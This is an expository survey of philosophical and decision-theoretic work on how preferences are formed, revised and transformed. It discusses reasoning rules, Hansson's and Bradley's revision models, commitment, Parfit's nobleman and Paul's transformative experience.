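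A reasoning rule is a pair (P, k), where P is a set of attitudes and k is a single attitude. If the agent's set of attitudes, C, contains everything in P, she adds k to C. A rule can combine attitudes of different types. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing can form the intention to undress. The agent applies her rules until none would add anything new, and she ends with the same attitudes whatever order she applies them in.

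Because Broome takes reasoning to be conscious and explicit, these rules can add attitudes but never remove them, and they cannot respond to the agent's lack of an attitude. The student can say "rather physics than law" to herself, but she has no sentence that expresses simply lacking a preference, since "I have no preference" expresses a belief about herself.

### A missing preference and a circular one

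Suppose that in February the student has compared medicine and physics with law but not yet with each other:

C = {medicine ≻ law, law ≻ physics}

Transitivity requires her to have a third preference. She applies the transitivity rule, adds medicine ≻ physics, and now satisfies the requirement without giving anything up.

Dietrich and colleagues' first theorem generalises this case. For any theory of rationality, there is a set of rules that lets an agent satisfy all the theory's closedness requirements from any starting point and never makes consistent attitudes inconsistent. An agent's attitudes are consistent in this sense if a fully rational person could have all of them, perhaps along with others. Without the consistency condition, the theorem would be trivial, because an agent whose rules led her to adopt every possible attitude would satisfy every closedness requirement.

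The proof assumes that the agent has one rule for each closedness requirement. If her attitudes are consistent, some fully rational person has all of them and more. That person satisfies the closedness requirements and so already has any attitude that the rules could add. The agent therefore acquires only attitudes compatible with her original ones. Real people presumably use fewer rules and take more steps.

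By May the student has come to prefer physics to medicine, but her comparisons with law are the same as before:

C = {physics ≻ medicine, medicine ≻ law, law ≻ physics}

She can apply the same transitivity rule.

1. From physics ≻ medicine and medicine ≻ law, she adds physics ≻ law. She still has law ≻ physics.
2. From medicine ≻ law and law ≻ physics, she adds medicine ≻ physics. From law ≻ physics and physics ≻ medicine, she adds law ≻ medicine.
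3. She now prefers each career to both of the others. Putting these preferences together, she comes to prefer each career to itself.

At the end she satisfies transitivity, because she has every preference it could require of her. But she still has the three preferences that formed the cycle, and she is much less coherent than when she started.

The second theorem is that no collection of rules achieves any consistency requirement. If someone starts with all the attitudes that a requirement forbids her to have together, she will still have them all when she finishes reasoning, because the rules only let her add attitudes. This applies to contradictory beliefs as much as to circular preferences, so it gives no special reason to doubt that people can reason with preferences.

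An agent can satisfy completeness requirements with rules that need no premises, such as "always come to prefer medicine to physics". But the third theorem shows that no collection of rules can achieve a completeness requirement and always preserve consistency if each of the attitudes that would satisfy the requirement can conflict with other attitudes, as preferences normally can.

To see why, imagine someone with no attitudes at all whose rules lead her to prefer medicine to physics. Rules cannot respond to the absence of attitudes, so the same rules would lead anyone to this preference, whatever attitudes they had. Someone who already preferred physics to law and law to medicine would then go from consistent preferences to circular ones. A similar problem arises if the rules lead to a preference for physics or to indifference.

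### Whether having no preference is a failure

The third theorem is a problem for anyone who thinks rationality requires ranking every pair of options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman would give up that requirement. If nothing the student believes or prefers gives her a basis for comparing medicine with physics, it seems harsh to call her irrational for not comparing them.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, leave room for this view in a more general model. They start with the set of all states of mind that a theory counts as rational, and use it to define three conditions on a person's attitudes as a whole. Her attitudes are consistent if they are part of a rational state of mind, complete if they contain a rational state of mind, and closed if they include every attitude they rationally imply. If a theory counts having no attitudes as rational, everyone's attitudes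 are already complete, so nobody needs to reason her way to completeness. For theories that make real demands of each type, the earlier results carry over to the whole mind. People can reason their way to closed attitudes without losing consistency, but they cannot reason their way to consistent attitudes, or to complete ones without risking consistency.

This matters to economists who study why people's choices between the same options change with the setting. Some call these reversals reasoning errors and use this to justify "nudges", changes in how options are presented that are meant to help people choose better. They assume that a person who reasoned properly would have a stable preference. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that she may lack a preference between the two options and be unable to form one by reasoning. If so, she makes no error in letting the setting determine her choice.

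### Letting reasoning drop attitudes

The second theorem is harder to accept, since hardly any decision theorist would give up the requirement that preferences not be circular. An obvious response is to let reasoning remove attitudes as well as add them. Dietrich and colleagues agree that people could then reason their way to consistency, and could also reach completeness if reasoning could start from the absence of an attitude.

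Broome thinks that reasoning cannot end in the absence of an attitude. The student might conclude that she ought not to prefer law to physics, but she then has a new belief alongside the old preference. The preference may fade later, though not through her reasoning, or it may stay, as the reluctant smoker's preference for smoking does.

Reasoning might still help her indirectly, by starting a change that an automatic process must complete. Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. She may have preferred law to physics because she thought physicists could not find work, and the preference may lapse once she has reasoned that they can. A preference may also need renewing from time to time, and a new, conflicting preference may prevent the renewal. Or a preference she formed deliberately may displace one she absorbed without thinking.

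The philosopher Daniel Drucker thinks this view of reasoning is too narrow. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and an argument convinces you that it is not. On Drucker's view, you lose the old belief through reasoning, just as you gain the new one, because sincerely saying "it is not raining" expresses both changes. Dietrich and colleagues reply that he counts as reasoning some processes that they would call automatic. The dispute is partly about the word "reasoning", but Drucker's description of the case is more natural, because people don't first conclude that it is not raining and only later lose the belief that it is.

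Circular preferences are a harder case than the rain, even for Drucker. In the rain argument, it is clear which belief to give up, but a cycle shows only that at least one of the three preferences has to go. A rule might lead the student to drop law ≻ physics because of the other two preferences, but a rule of the same form would lead her to drop either of the others. Her final preferences would therefore depend on which rule she applied first, whereas order makes no difference when rules only add attitudes. The timing would matter too, because if she had already applied the transitivity rule until it yielded nothing new, she could drop law ≻ physics and immediately derive it again from law ≻ medicine and medicine ≻ physics.

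Even the February case has more than one solution. Suppose the student sees that her preferences commit her to preferring medicine to physics, and is appalled. She could also satisfy transitivity by giving up one of the preferences that led there, as people often do when they dislike a conclusion. Broome's rules only allow her to move from premises to conclusion. Letting her drop attitudes removes the impossibility, but coherence does not determine which attitude she should drop.

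### Choosing between conclusions

Sometimes an agent's attitudes allow rival conclusions even when nothing is wrong with those attitudes. Dietrich and Staras adapt an example of Broome's about a traveller who intends to visit Venice. She believes that she can get there only by boat or by train, and that the two are equally good. She can conclude "So, I shall take the boat" or "So, I shall take the train". Broome thinks that she can reason to either intention just as she would if the other option were unavailable.

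The difficulty is to explain why the traveller forms only one intention. If she has a rule for each conclusion, she can apply both and end up intending to take the boat and also intending to take the train. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because it cannot choose. A donkey that intended to go to both at once might starve too. Dietrich and Staras give four possible explanations of how the traveller avoids forming both intentions.

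- She first concludes that she will take a boat or a train. Later, a decision or an automatic process narrows this down.
- She reasons partly from not having either intention yet, so she cannot repeat the reasoning once she has one. This requires reasoning from an absence, which Broome does not allow.
- When she starts to reason again, she remembers that she intends to take the boat, and it no longer seems right to conclude that she will take the train.
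- She relies on a further belief, that she has not yet settled how to travel, which becomes false as soon as she settles it.

The first explanation is easier to accept for intentions than for preferences. A traveller can intend to take a boat or a train, but it is unclear what it would mean to have a preference for "medicine over physics or physics over medicine".

Dietrich and Staras's formal model describes only the result and leaves open which explanation is right. An indeterministic rule is a pair (P, K), where P is a set of premises and K is a set of possible conclusions. If the agent has every attitude in P and none in K, she adds any one attitude from K. The consequence operator Cn maps her initial state of mind to every state she could reach by reasoning as far as her rules allow. With ordinary rules, there is only one such state.

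Here is an invented example with preferences. Twin sisters both prefer medicine to law, and both believe that their reasons do not settle whether medicine or physics is better for them. Call this shared state of mind C. They both follow the transitivity rule and also an indeterministic rule that leads from the belief about their reasons to either medicine ≻ physics or physics ≻ medicine. Each twin can end up in one of two states:

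Cn(C) = { C ∪ {medicine ≻ physics}, C ∪ {physics ≻ medicine, physics ≻ law} }

If one twin concludes that she prefers medicine to physics, she has nothing more to infer. If the other concludes that she prefers physics to medicine, she can combine this with medicine ≻ law to infer that she also prefers physics to law. The twins started with the same attitudes and rules, and neither left out an inference, but they rank medicine and physics in opposite ways. An observer who knew everything about C could not have deduced which twin would prefer which subject. Dietrich and Staras therefore think that logical entailment cannot fully describe even an ideal reasoner, since she may reach conclusions that her initial attitudes allow but do not entail.

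They prove that all such operators have three properties. First, the agent never loses an attitude by reasoning. Second, once she has finished, reasoning again changes nothing. Third, if she starts with all of a second agent's attitudes and some more, any state she reaches will include all the attitudes in at least one of the states the second agent could reach.

That does not guarantee she ends up coherent. Suppose the twins' cousin follows the same rules and starts with the same attitudes, but also prefers law to physics. If she applies the transitivity rule first, she infers that she prefers medicine to physics, and the choice never arises. But if she chooses first, she may choose physics over medicine, and then she has the same cycle the student had in May. A sensible person would work out what her existing preferences imply before making a free choice, but these rules don't make the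 cousin do so.

She could avoid the problem with better rules. Dietrich and colleagues note that the negative result about completeness no longer holds if reasoning can be indeterministic. For example, she could have a separate rule for each consistent state of mind, whose possible conclusions include only attitudes that fit that state. She could then add one attitude at a time until she had a view about everything. This works because an indeterministic rule applies only when she has none of its possible conclusions, so her lack of an attitude now affects which rules apply. Whether Broome could accept this as reasoning depends on which of the four explanations is true.

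One could also doubt that both twins are rational. The operator shows what their rules can lead to, but it does not show whether the rules are good. Broome holds that reasoning is correct if rationality permits a person to base the conclusion on the premises, and he thinks the traveller reasons correctly either way. Dietrich and Staras suspect that, to reason correctly, she must also believe that she has not yet settled how to travel. They also find it harder to think of convincing examples when all the attitudes are of one type, such as desires. A critic could say that someone whose reasons do not settle the matter should remain undecided. On Chang's view, each twin could give herself a reason for her ranking by committing herself to a consideration, but in this model neither twin needs a reason to draw one conclusion rather than the other.

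### Whether the conclusion can be a fundamental preference

A preference that the student infers from two others is derived, but a rule's premises need not include a preference. For example, a rule could lead from the belief that finding things out is more worthwhile than looking after people to a preference for finding things out. A preference formed this way would be fundamental, because it would be based on a belief and not on any other preference.

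The theorems don't establish whether anyone can follow such a rule. Hume would say that the belief could not move her without a desire, while Raz would see nothing unusual in the inference. Dietrich and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of which rules are correct, and their proofs are compatible with either view. They could also write down a rule that leads from the belief that an uncle will pay someone for having a preference to the preference itself, though hardly anyone thinks a person can reason like that.

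The notation also does not show whether a particular change came about through reasoning. If a student believes that research is worthwhile and later comes to prefer physics, a theorist can write the change as a pair (P, k) even if poor sleep caused it and the belief played no part. To say that she followed the rule, the theorist needs evidence that the belief caused the preference and that the preference seemed to her to follow from the belief.

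## Formal rules for revising preferences without contradiction

To break the cycle in her preferences, the student has to give one of them up, but Broome's rules only add attitudes, so she cannot use them to decide which. Other theorists take one changed preference as given and ask what the rest of the ranking should look like afterwards. This work would have much less to explain if fundamental preferences never changed, and two Chicago economists argued that economists should assume they don't.

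### The case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They defended this assumption as a method and did not claim to prove it directly. They argued that attributing a change in behaviour to a change in taste gives up on explaining it, so economists should assume fixed tastes and keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge.

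Stigler and Becker's main device is to distinguish what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses goods, time and skill to produce things such as music appreciation, and its tastes are for these products. Callard's Bill, for example, takes a class to learn to love classical music. Suppose that an hour of listening gives him one unit of appreciation at first and three units after a year of concerts. A unit now takes him twenty minutes instead of sixty, so he consumes more of it, as he might buy more of anything whose price fell. On this view, he wanted appreciation just as much before he took the class.

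Unlike goods that people enjoy more with practice, heroin produces less euphoria per dose the more an addict has used it. Suppose a dose gives ten units of euphoria at first and later only four. An addict who cuts back from ten units to eight now needs two doses instead of one, so he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria. This happens only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back only a little when it becomes more expensive. Stigler and Becker therefore predicted that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug, but would have a larger effect on goods that people enjoy more with practice.

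In fashion, people want social distinction. Someone who buys a new jacket wants to adopt early what others will soon approve of, and has to keep changing jackets to keep the same distinction. This would explain why there are fashions in clothes but not in engine pistons, which nobody sees, and more fashion in furniture than in houses, which last too long.

Stigler and Becker's explanation of fashion is good, and it gives reason to hesitate before attributing a change in behaviour to a change in fundamental preferences. Their explanation of heroin is less convincing. They complained that economists invoke changes of taste ad hoc, to cover up failures of analysis. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines how much behaviour their approach can explain, and argues in reply that the assumptions about belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad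 hoc and no better supported by evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), add that heroin acts on the nervous system. If preferences are mental states that depend on the nervous system, it would be surprising if the drug left all the fundamental ones unchanged.

*Preference Discovery* models a milder view, that people have stable tastes but may have to try things to find out what they like. This fits a student who says she wanted physics all along. But Bill would probably say much the same after his year of concerts whether he had discovered a taste or acquired one, so we cannot tell from his testimony which happened.

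### Four kinds of change

In the 1990s Sven Ove Hansson adapted AGM, a theory of belief revision named after its three creators' initials, to preferences. He represents a person's state of mind as a set of rankings, and she has a preference only if every ranking in the set includes it. If one ranking puts law first and another puts it last, she has no settled view about law. Hansson distinguishes four basic kinds of change.

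| Operation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The person gains a preference | The student comes to prefer physics to medicine |
| Contraction | The person loses a preference | She stops preferring medicine to law and has no view about them |
| Addition | A new option becomes available | A biology department offers her a place |
| Subtraction | An option disappears | The law school withdraws its offer |

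Revision and contraction can remove preferences because Hansson describes the state a person should end up in, not the conscious steps she would take to get there.

### The rule of least change

There are usually several ways to fit a new preference in. Hansson's rule is to choose the consistent ranking most similar to the old one. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, works this out for a diner with three restaurants to choose from, and the student's case has the same structure. In March she ranked medicine first, law second and physics third. Now she comes to prefer physics to medicine. Three strict rankings include the new preference:

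| New ranking | Comparisons reversed | Distance from the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| law ≻ physics ≻ medicine | medicine/physics, medicine/law | 4 |
| physics ≻ medicine ≻ law | medicine/physics, law/physics | 4 |
| physics ≻ law ≻ medicine | all three | 6 |

Each reversal adds two to the distance, because it removes one preference and adds its opposite. The rule excludes the last ranking, since the student can accommodate her new preference without reversing everything. It allows both of the others, which correspond to the two ways of breaking her cycle. If she kept both as possibilities, she would prefer physics to medicine and would know that law belonged either first or last.

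Hansson's full rule can break the tie by letting the theorist specify which options the experience has "loosened". Comparisons that involve a loosened option change first. If the student had been thinking about how good physics is, physics is loosened, so she keeps medicine above law and moves physics to the top. If she had been thinking about how bad night shifts are, medicine is loosened and falls to the bottom. Both results seem sensible, but they depend on why she changed her mind, which the theorist has to supply from outside the ranking. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* develops a related theory, in which the preferences a person trusts more serve as anchors when she revises the others.

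A person who has compared fewer options may have to give up fewer preferences when she revises them. Suppose two people both prefer medicine to law and law to physics. The first has never compared medicine with physics, but the second has, and he prefers medicine. Both then come to prefer physics to law, and later law to medicine. The first person can accept both changes without further revision. The second still prefers medicine to physics, which now completes a cycle, so he must drop either that preference or his new preference for physics over law. Grüne-Yanoff has to relax transitivity to describe the first person, because otherwise her original two preferences would commit her to preferring medicine to physics.

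Least change can also be the wrong policy, because a person may have a reason to change more than consistency requires. Grüne-Yanoff accepts this and gives the example of a diner who ranks an Afghan restaurant above a Bangladeshi one and both above a Chinese one, then comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very alike, he has grounds to rank the Chinese one above both. This favours ranking the Chinese restaurant first, the Afghan second and the Bangladeshi third. That reverses only two of his original comparisons, and the least-change rule already permits it. Grüne-Yanoff mistakenly takes the example to favour reversing all three.

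Suppose a student ranked three courses by the salaries they lead to, but now cares only about free time. If the course with the highest salary leaves the least free time, and the one with the lowest salary leaves the most, she should reverse the whole ranking. Under the least-change rule, she would keep one of her old comparisons despite no longer having any reason for it, because the rule minimizes the number of changed preferences regardless of the reasons for them. Dietrich and List's model, with its fixed weighing relation, handles this case because one change in the reasons that motivate a person can reverse many of her preferences at once.

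### Bradley's rule for beliefs and desires

Bradley starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person gives every proposition a probability, P, and a desirability, V. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

Bradley compares three models. In the simplest, only a person's information changes. The second also allows changes in her prior beliefs, and the third, generalised conditioning, allows changes in her fundamental desires as well. It begins with a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The person changes her probabilities or desirabilities for these, and two equations give the new values, marked with a star, for any other proposition X:

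P*(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) × P*(Aᵢ)

V*(X) = Σ [V(X and Aᵢ) + V*(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P*(Aᵢ | X)

The first equation weights the old probability of X given each possibility by that possibility's new probability. The second adjusts the old desirability of each way X could be true by the change in the corresponding possibility's desirability, then averages the results.

Suppose a student will get into exactly one of two courses, physics or medicine, and thinks each is equally likely. Her working life will consist mainly of research or mainly of looking after people. She puts the chance of a research life at 0.8 if she gets into physics and 0.2 if she gets into medicine. In March she gives a research life a desirability of 40 and a caring life 60, whichever course leads to it. By May she gives a research life 70, and her beliefs haven't changed.

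| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| A life of research | 40 | 70 |
| A life of looking after people | 60 | 60 |
| Physics admits her | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 | 0.8 × (40 + 30) + 0.2 × 60 = 68 |
| Medicine admits her | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56 | 0.2 × (40 + 30) + 0.8 × 60 = 62 |

The first equation leaves the probability that she is admitted to physics at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second updates her ranking of the courses to reflect the change in her fundamental preference, and she now prefers physics to medicine. The rule assumes that some of her attitudes stay fixed. For instance, if she would rather reach a research life through medicine than through physics, she must still have that preference after the change.

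The equations do not explain why research went from 40 to 70. Bradley's earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats this kind of change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than a mechanical result of existing desires and new information. This allows that the student reasoned her way to the new number, but also that it changed because she slept badly. Any change from one coherent state of mind to another also counts as generalised conditioning on some set of possibilities, so the rule forbids nothing until someone specifies which possibilities the change started from.

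### Grüne-Yanoff's objection

Grüne-Yanoff mainly objects that Bradley's rule doesn't help when a person changes her mind about a single pair of options. If the possibilities are the three courses themselves, the second equation, applied to law, reduces to V*(law) = V*(law), so the student has to supply the new value herself. Suppose she gave medicine a desirability of 3, law 2 and physics 1. She could now lower medicine to 0, raise physics to 4, or swap the two values. These changes produce the three rankings in the earlier table, and Bradley's model has no measure of similarity between old and new desirabilities that would favour one of them.

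Grüne-Yanoff tries two versions of such a measure. The first counts how many options get a new number. This agrees with Hansson's rule when there are three options, but not always with four. With four options, moving one from first place to last changes only one number, so it counts as a very small change even though it reverses three comparisons. The second version adds up how far the numbers move. After rescaling, this puts all three of the student's rankings at the same distance from the old one. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons is better.

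The objection shows that Bradley's rule is incomplete, but counting comparisons has a weakness too, because it treats reversing a near tie as at least as large a change as reversing a strong preference. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that Bradley's model contains information about degrees of desire and belief that Hansson's lacks. The two approaches may also be closer than this comparison suggests, because *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* finds that, under suitable conditions, one can derive the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs from a rule of least change for preferences.

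### Whether a preference changes at all

Hansson and Bradley both assume that something has already changed, while Strohmaier and Messerli want to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. After both see a patient die, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine. By stipulation, neither learns anything relevant from the death, because both already knew that patients die and what it would be like.

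Strohmaier and Messerli's explanation is that Paris was more committed to her preference. They use "commitment" to mean how hard a preference is to change, which differs from how strong it is. A fickle lover's preference is strong but may not last the week. Most people's preference for having $1,010 in the bank over $1,000 is weak, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse it.

In the model, each preference has a commitment value. Each experience has an intensity and suggests one or more new preferences. Two conditions then determine what happens.

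1. Consider every rational ranking that includes the suggested preferences. For each one, add up the commitments to the present preferences that the person would have to give up. If she changes, she adopts the ranking with the smallest total.
2. She changes if and only if the intensity of the experience is at least as great as that total.

The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to the opposite preference is 6 and Paris's is 8. Doyle therefore switches to preferring physics, since 7 ≥ 6, but Paris does not, since 7 < 8. Someone with a commitment of exactly 7 would also switch.

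The model can also break the tie that remained under the least-change rule. Suppose the student in March has a commitment of 3 to medicine over physics, 5 to medicine over law and 2 to law over physics. Moving medicine to the bottom would reverse commitments totalling 3 + 5 = 8, while moving physics to the top would reverse commitments totalling 3 + 2 = 5. An experience with an intensity of 7 would therefore lead her to put physics first, medicine second and law third.

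However, adding up commitments means that the law school's offer, which she does not intend to accept, can strongly protect her preference for medicine, and it is hard to see why it should. If her commitment to law over physics were 6 instead of 2, the smallest change would require giving up commitments totalling 8, and the same experience would not change her ranking. Without the offer, the experience would have had to overcome only her commitment of 3, and she would have switched. Strohmaier and Messerli also sketch a version in which commitments have levels, such as high, medium and low, and an experience can overturn preferences up to a certain level. That version need not add commitments, so it could avoid the problem.

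It is also unclear how much the model explains. Strohmaier and Messerli compare a robust preference to a plate that survives a journey, either because someone packed it well or because it does not break easily. Commitment could be like the packing, a separate state of mind that protects the preference. But if it is just the preference's resistance to change, saying that Paris had a commitment of 8 only restates that this experience would not move her. To test the model, someone would have to measure the intensity of an experience without looking at whether the person changed. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, but admit that this is a simplification and would be difficult to do.

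They also give the model a normative reading, on which a rational person should not change her preferences unless an experience is intense enough. This is a plausible way to stop trivial experiences, such as a paper cut, from making a student reconsider her career. But intensity is a poor measure of how good a reason is. A terrible migraine during a physics lecture is intense but has little bearing on whether physics is worth studying, while an hour spent quietly following a good argument may hardly feel intense at all. If the student calmly reasoned her way to physics, this reading implies that she should ignore her conclusion unless her commitments were very weak.

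### Whether stability is rational or only useful

All this assumes that it is better to change less. Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, under which a person is justified in keeping a preference that fits with her others until she has reasons to give it up that are at least as good as her reasons to keep it. He offers three arguments for it, and Strohmaier and Messerli use versions of them to support their own model.

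One argument for keeping existing preferences is that changing them takes effort. The student has to work out what else must change, and then stop wanting what she has decided not to want, which can be very hard with appetites and addictions. This effort is a good reason not to reopen a question without cause, but it has no more bearing on whether medicine is the better life than the $10,000 her uncle offered her for preferring it. Once she has reconsidered and physics looks better, the effort of changing cannot make medicine look better again. The years of training she would lose do belong in the comparison, because they are a real drawback of switching to physics.

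The argument from past investment is that a preference stores the results of earlier thinking. If someone has forgotten why she preferred medicine but remembers spending a winter deciding, her preference is some evidence that medicine had more in its favour. This argument comes closest to showing that stability is rational in itself, because it concerns the merits of the options. It works only if the preference could be correct or mistaken, which a follower of Hume would deny about fundamental preferences, and only if the preference came from careful thought. Grüne-Yanoff's principle has no such restriction, so it would also justify Mele's brainwashed philosopher, Beth, in keeping the values her dean had implanted, provided that they fit together and she has no better reason to drop them.

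The principle is also too weak for the use Grüne-Yanoff makes of it. He takes it to rule out unnecessary changes, but it holds that the student is justified in keeping an undefeated preference, which sounds like permission. Someone could accept that permission and still see nothing irrational in giving up a harmless preference just for variety. This gap matters little if changing preferences is burdensome, but then the reason to avoid unnecessary changes is the burden rather than the principle.

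The third argument is that people need stable preferences to make long plans and to remain recognisably themselves. Strohmaier and Messerli connect it with Michael Bratman's view that intentions help people with limited time and attention by making it rational not to keep reconsidering. Bratman's view supports a habit of leaving settled questions alone, but not goal preservation, in which an agent acts to keep its goals from changing. People can also make long plans when their preferences will change, so long as they can predict the changes. For example, an eighteen-year-old student who expects to care more about living near her family at thirty-five can choose a course with that in mind, though she then has to decide how much weight to give her future preferences.

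## Decision theory for choices that will change the chooser

A student who plans around what she will want at thirty-five takes her later preferences into account. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who wanted to stop his later preferences from affecting what happened to his land. The nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". Years later he does ask, and says that he releases her from the promise. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), she thinks that only the young man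 could release her, and that he no longer exists.

Parfit (1973) argued that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that when they are weak, the earlier self's commitments bind the later self less. This view only partly helps the wife. If the older man is in effect someone else, he cannot release her from a promise she made to her young husband. But in that case the young man was also giving away land that belongs to someone else, since the older man inherits it.

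Philosophers call an arrangement like the Russian's a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou finds such contracts especially fitting in cases like saving for retirement, where at every age a person would rather leave the saving to her future selves. But all her selves would rather they all save than none do, so a contract can help them all. The Russian's contract is different, because his older self does not want the peasants to have the land at all.

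### Big decisions

The Russian expects to change no matter what he does. In other cases, the choice itself causes the change. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thought decision theory suited ordinary decisions, but not trivial ones or those that transform the person who makes them. Her *Opting*, from the 1980s, had already contrasted deliberately choosing a transformation, which she called opting, with converting and drifting.

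One of her examples is a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. He had preferred not to acquire a boring parent's preferences, but once he had them, he approved of having them. Because his higher-order preferences had changed too, we cannot use them to judge whether he chose well unless we first decide whether to rely on the ones he held before or after having the child.

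The economists Heifetz and Minelli call a big decision self-justifying if the person does not regret it once her tastes have adjusted. The father's decision passes this test. But if he had stayed childless, he might have looked at his friends and been equally glad, in which case the test would favour neither choice. Beth, the philosopher in Mele's example, does not regret her new values either, even though her dean had her brainwashed.

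### Paul's argument

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about people who, unlike the boring father, do not have a fair idea of what they will become. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not learn without having it and also changes her core preferences. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but usually leaves their core preferences unchanged. Paul's main example of a transformative experience is having a first child, and another is becoming a vampire.

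For someone deciding whether to have a child, the argument runs like this:

1. What matters most in such a personal decision is subjective value, meaning the value of what it would be like to live each of the possible lives.
2. To choose rationally by the usual method, she must put a value on each possible outcome and choose the option with the highest expected utility.
3. To choose authentically, she must find these values by imagining each life from the inside. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, compare this to watching two films in her head, one with a child and one without.
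4. She cannot imagine what being a parent is like until she is one, so she cannot put a reliable value on it.
5. Even if she could imagine it, parenthood may change what she cares about most, so she would not know how much she would value it by then.
6. She therefore cannot make the choice both rationally and authentically by the usual method.

A woman deciding whether to have a child might know exactly how likely her relationship is to last and her income to hold up. But if she does not know what being a parent would be worth to her in any of these situations, she cannot calculate the expected value of having a child. She also cannot approach parenthood gradually, as Callard's aspirant approaches music.

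Critics have attacked the first step because people have children for many reasons besides how it will feel. In 2018 Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed a method that works even when a person doesn't know how parenthood will feel. She gives each consideration a weight and divides one point between the two options according to how far the consideration favours each. Suppose her partner's wish for a child has a weight of 0.4 and counts entirely in favour, money has 0.35 and counts equally both ways, and the experience of parenthood has 0.25 and is unknown. Having a child scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575. Staying childless scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425, so she can decide without knowing what parenthood is like. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much such considerations mattered to them, the weights they gave would often have allowed a decision like this,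 and parents gave weights similar to those of people without children.

The method works because it limits how much the unknown experience can count. Paul had argued in 2015 that this experience might be so wonderful or so terrible that it outweighed everything else. But if the mere possibility of an extreme experience is enough to block a decision, it will also block many ordinary ones, such as moving in with a friend. Paul later seems to have accepted Reuter and Messerli's method in theory and objected to their survey evidence instead. In 2021, Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett suggested that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate, which is a reasonable worry about the survey answers.

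### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul thinks a person can still rationally choose to have children. She can ask instead whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and to become whoever she would then be. Paul calls the value of finding out "revelatory value", and thinks even an experience that makes her less happy can have it. For example, someone who has never tried durian cannot say how much she would enjoy it, but she may know that she wants to discover how it tastes.

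It is doubtful whether choosing parenthood in order to discover what it is like would be authentic by Paul's own standard, which requires "experiential or imaginative acquaintance" with what a person is deliberating about. As Mathony and Messerli point out, a prospective parent does not seem to need to imagine parenthood from the inside to know whether she wants to discover it. If authenticity requires that kind of imagining, the choice is not authentic. If it does not, she could perhaps have relied on other people's testimony in the first place.

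Paul could answer that the chooser is now deliberating about discovery, and knows from experience what discovering things is like. This answer might work for trying durian. It is less convincing for having a first child, because having liked earlier surprises tells her little about a discovery that takes over her life. Discovery also gives no guidance when both options are new. If the student has never worked as a doctor or as a physicist, she will find out something important either way. And hardly anyone thinks that learning what prison is like is much of a reason to go there.

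### Other people's experience

A simpler reply to Paul is that a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that she can learn its value from what others say, how they behave, and similar experiences of her own. Someone who has never had a kidney stone cannot imagine the pain exactly, but she has excellent evidence that it is bad.

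Paul answers that parents differ, and that nobody knows which psychological similarities between a woman and her friends would make her react as they did. That is true, but it is a reason to use probabilities. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood. A woman with no reason to think herself unusual can put her own chance of regret at roughly one in five, much as a patient uses the published risks of an operation. Paul would still say that she had handed an intimate decision over to statistics, though many people would think it sensible to learn from what parents report.

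Studies have also tested how well people imagine their future feelings. Typically, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event such as an HIV diagnosis or a football match, and a second group reports how happy they are after it happens. Mathony and Messerli examined 84 such studies from an earlier review. They excluded many, mostly because those studies measured particular emotions rather than happiness in general, and sorted the rest by whether the event was transformative.

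| Kind of event | Studies | People | Average forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.706 |
| Not transformative | 44 | 4,104 | 0.697 |

The errors are in standard deviations, and both are medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb. If transformative events were especially hard to imagine, the error in the top row should be clearly larger. Mathony and Messerli found the two errors statistically equivalent and concluded that Paul's main claim about imagination is false.

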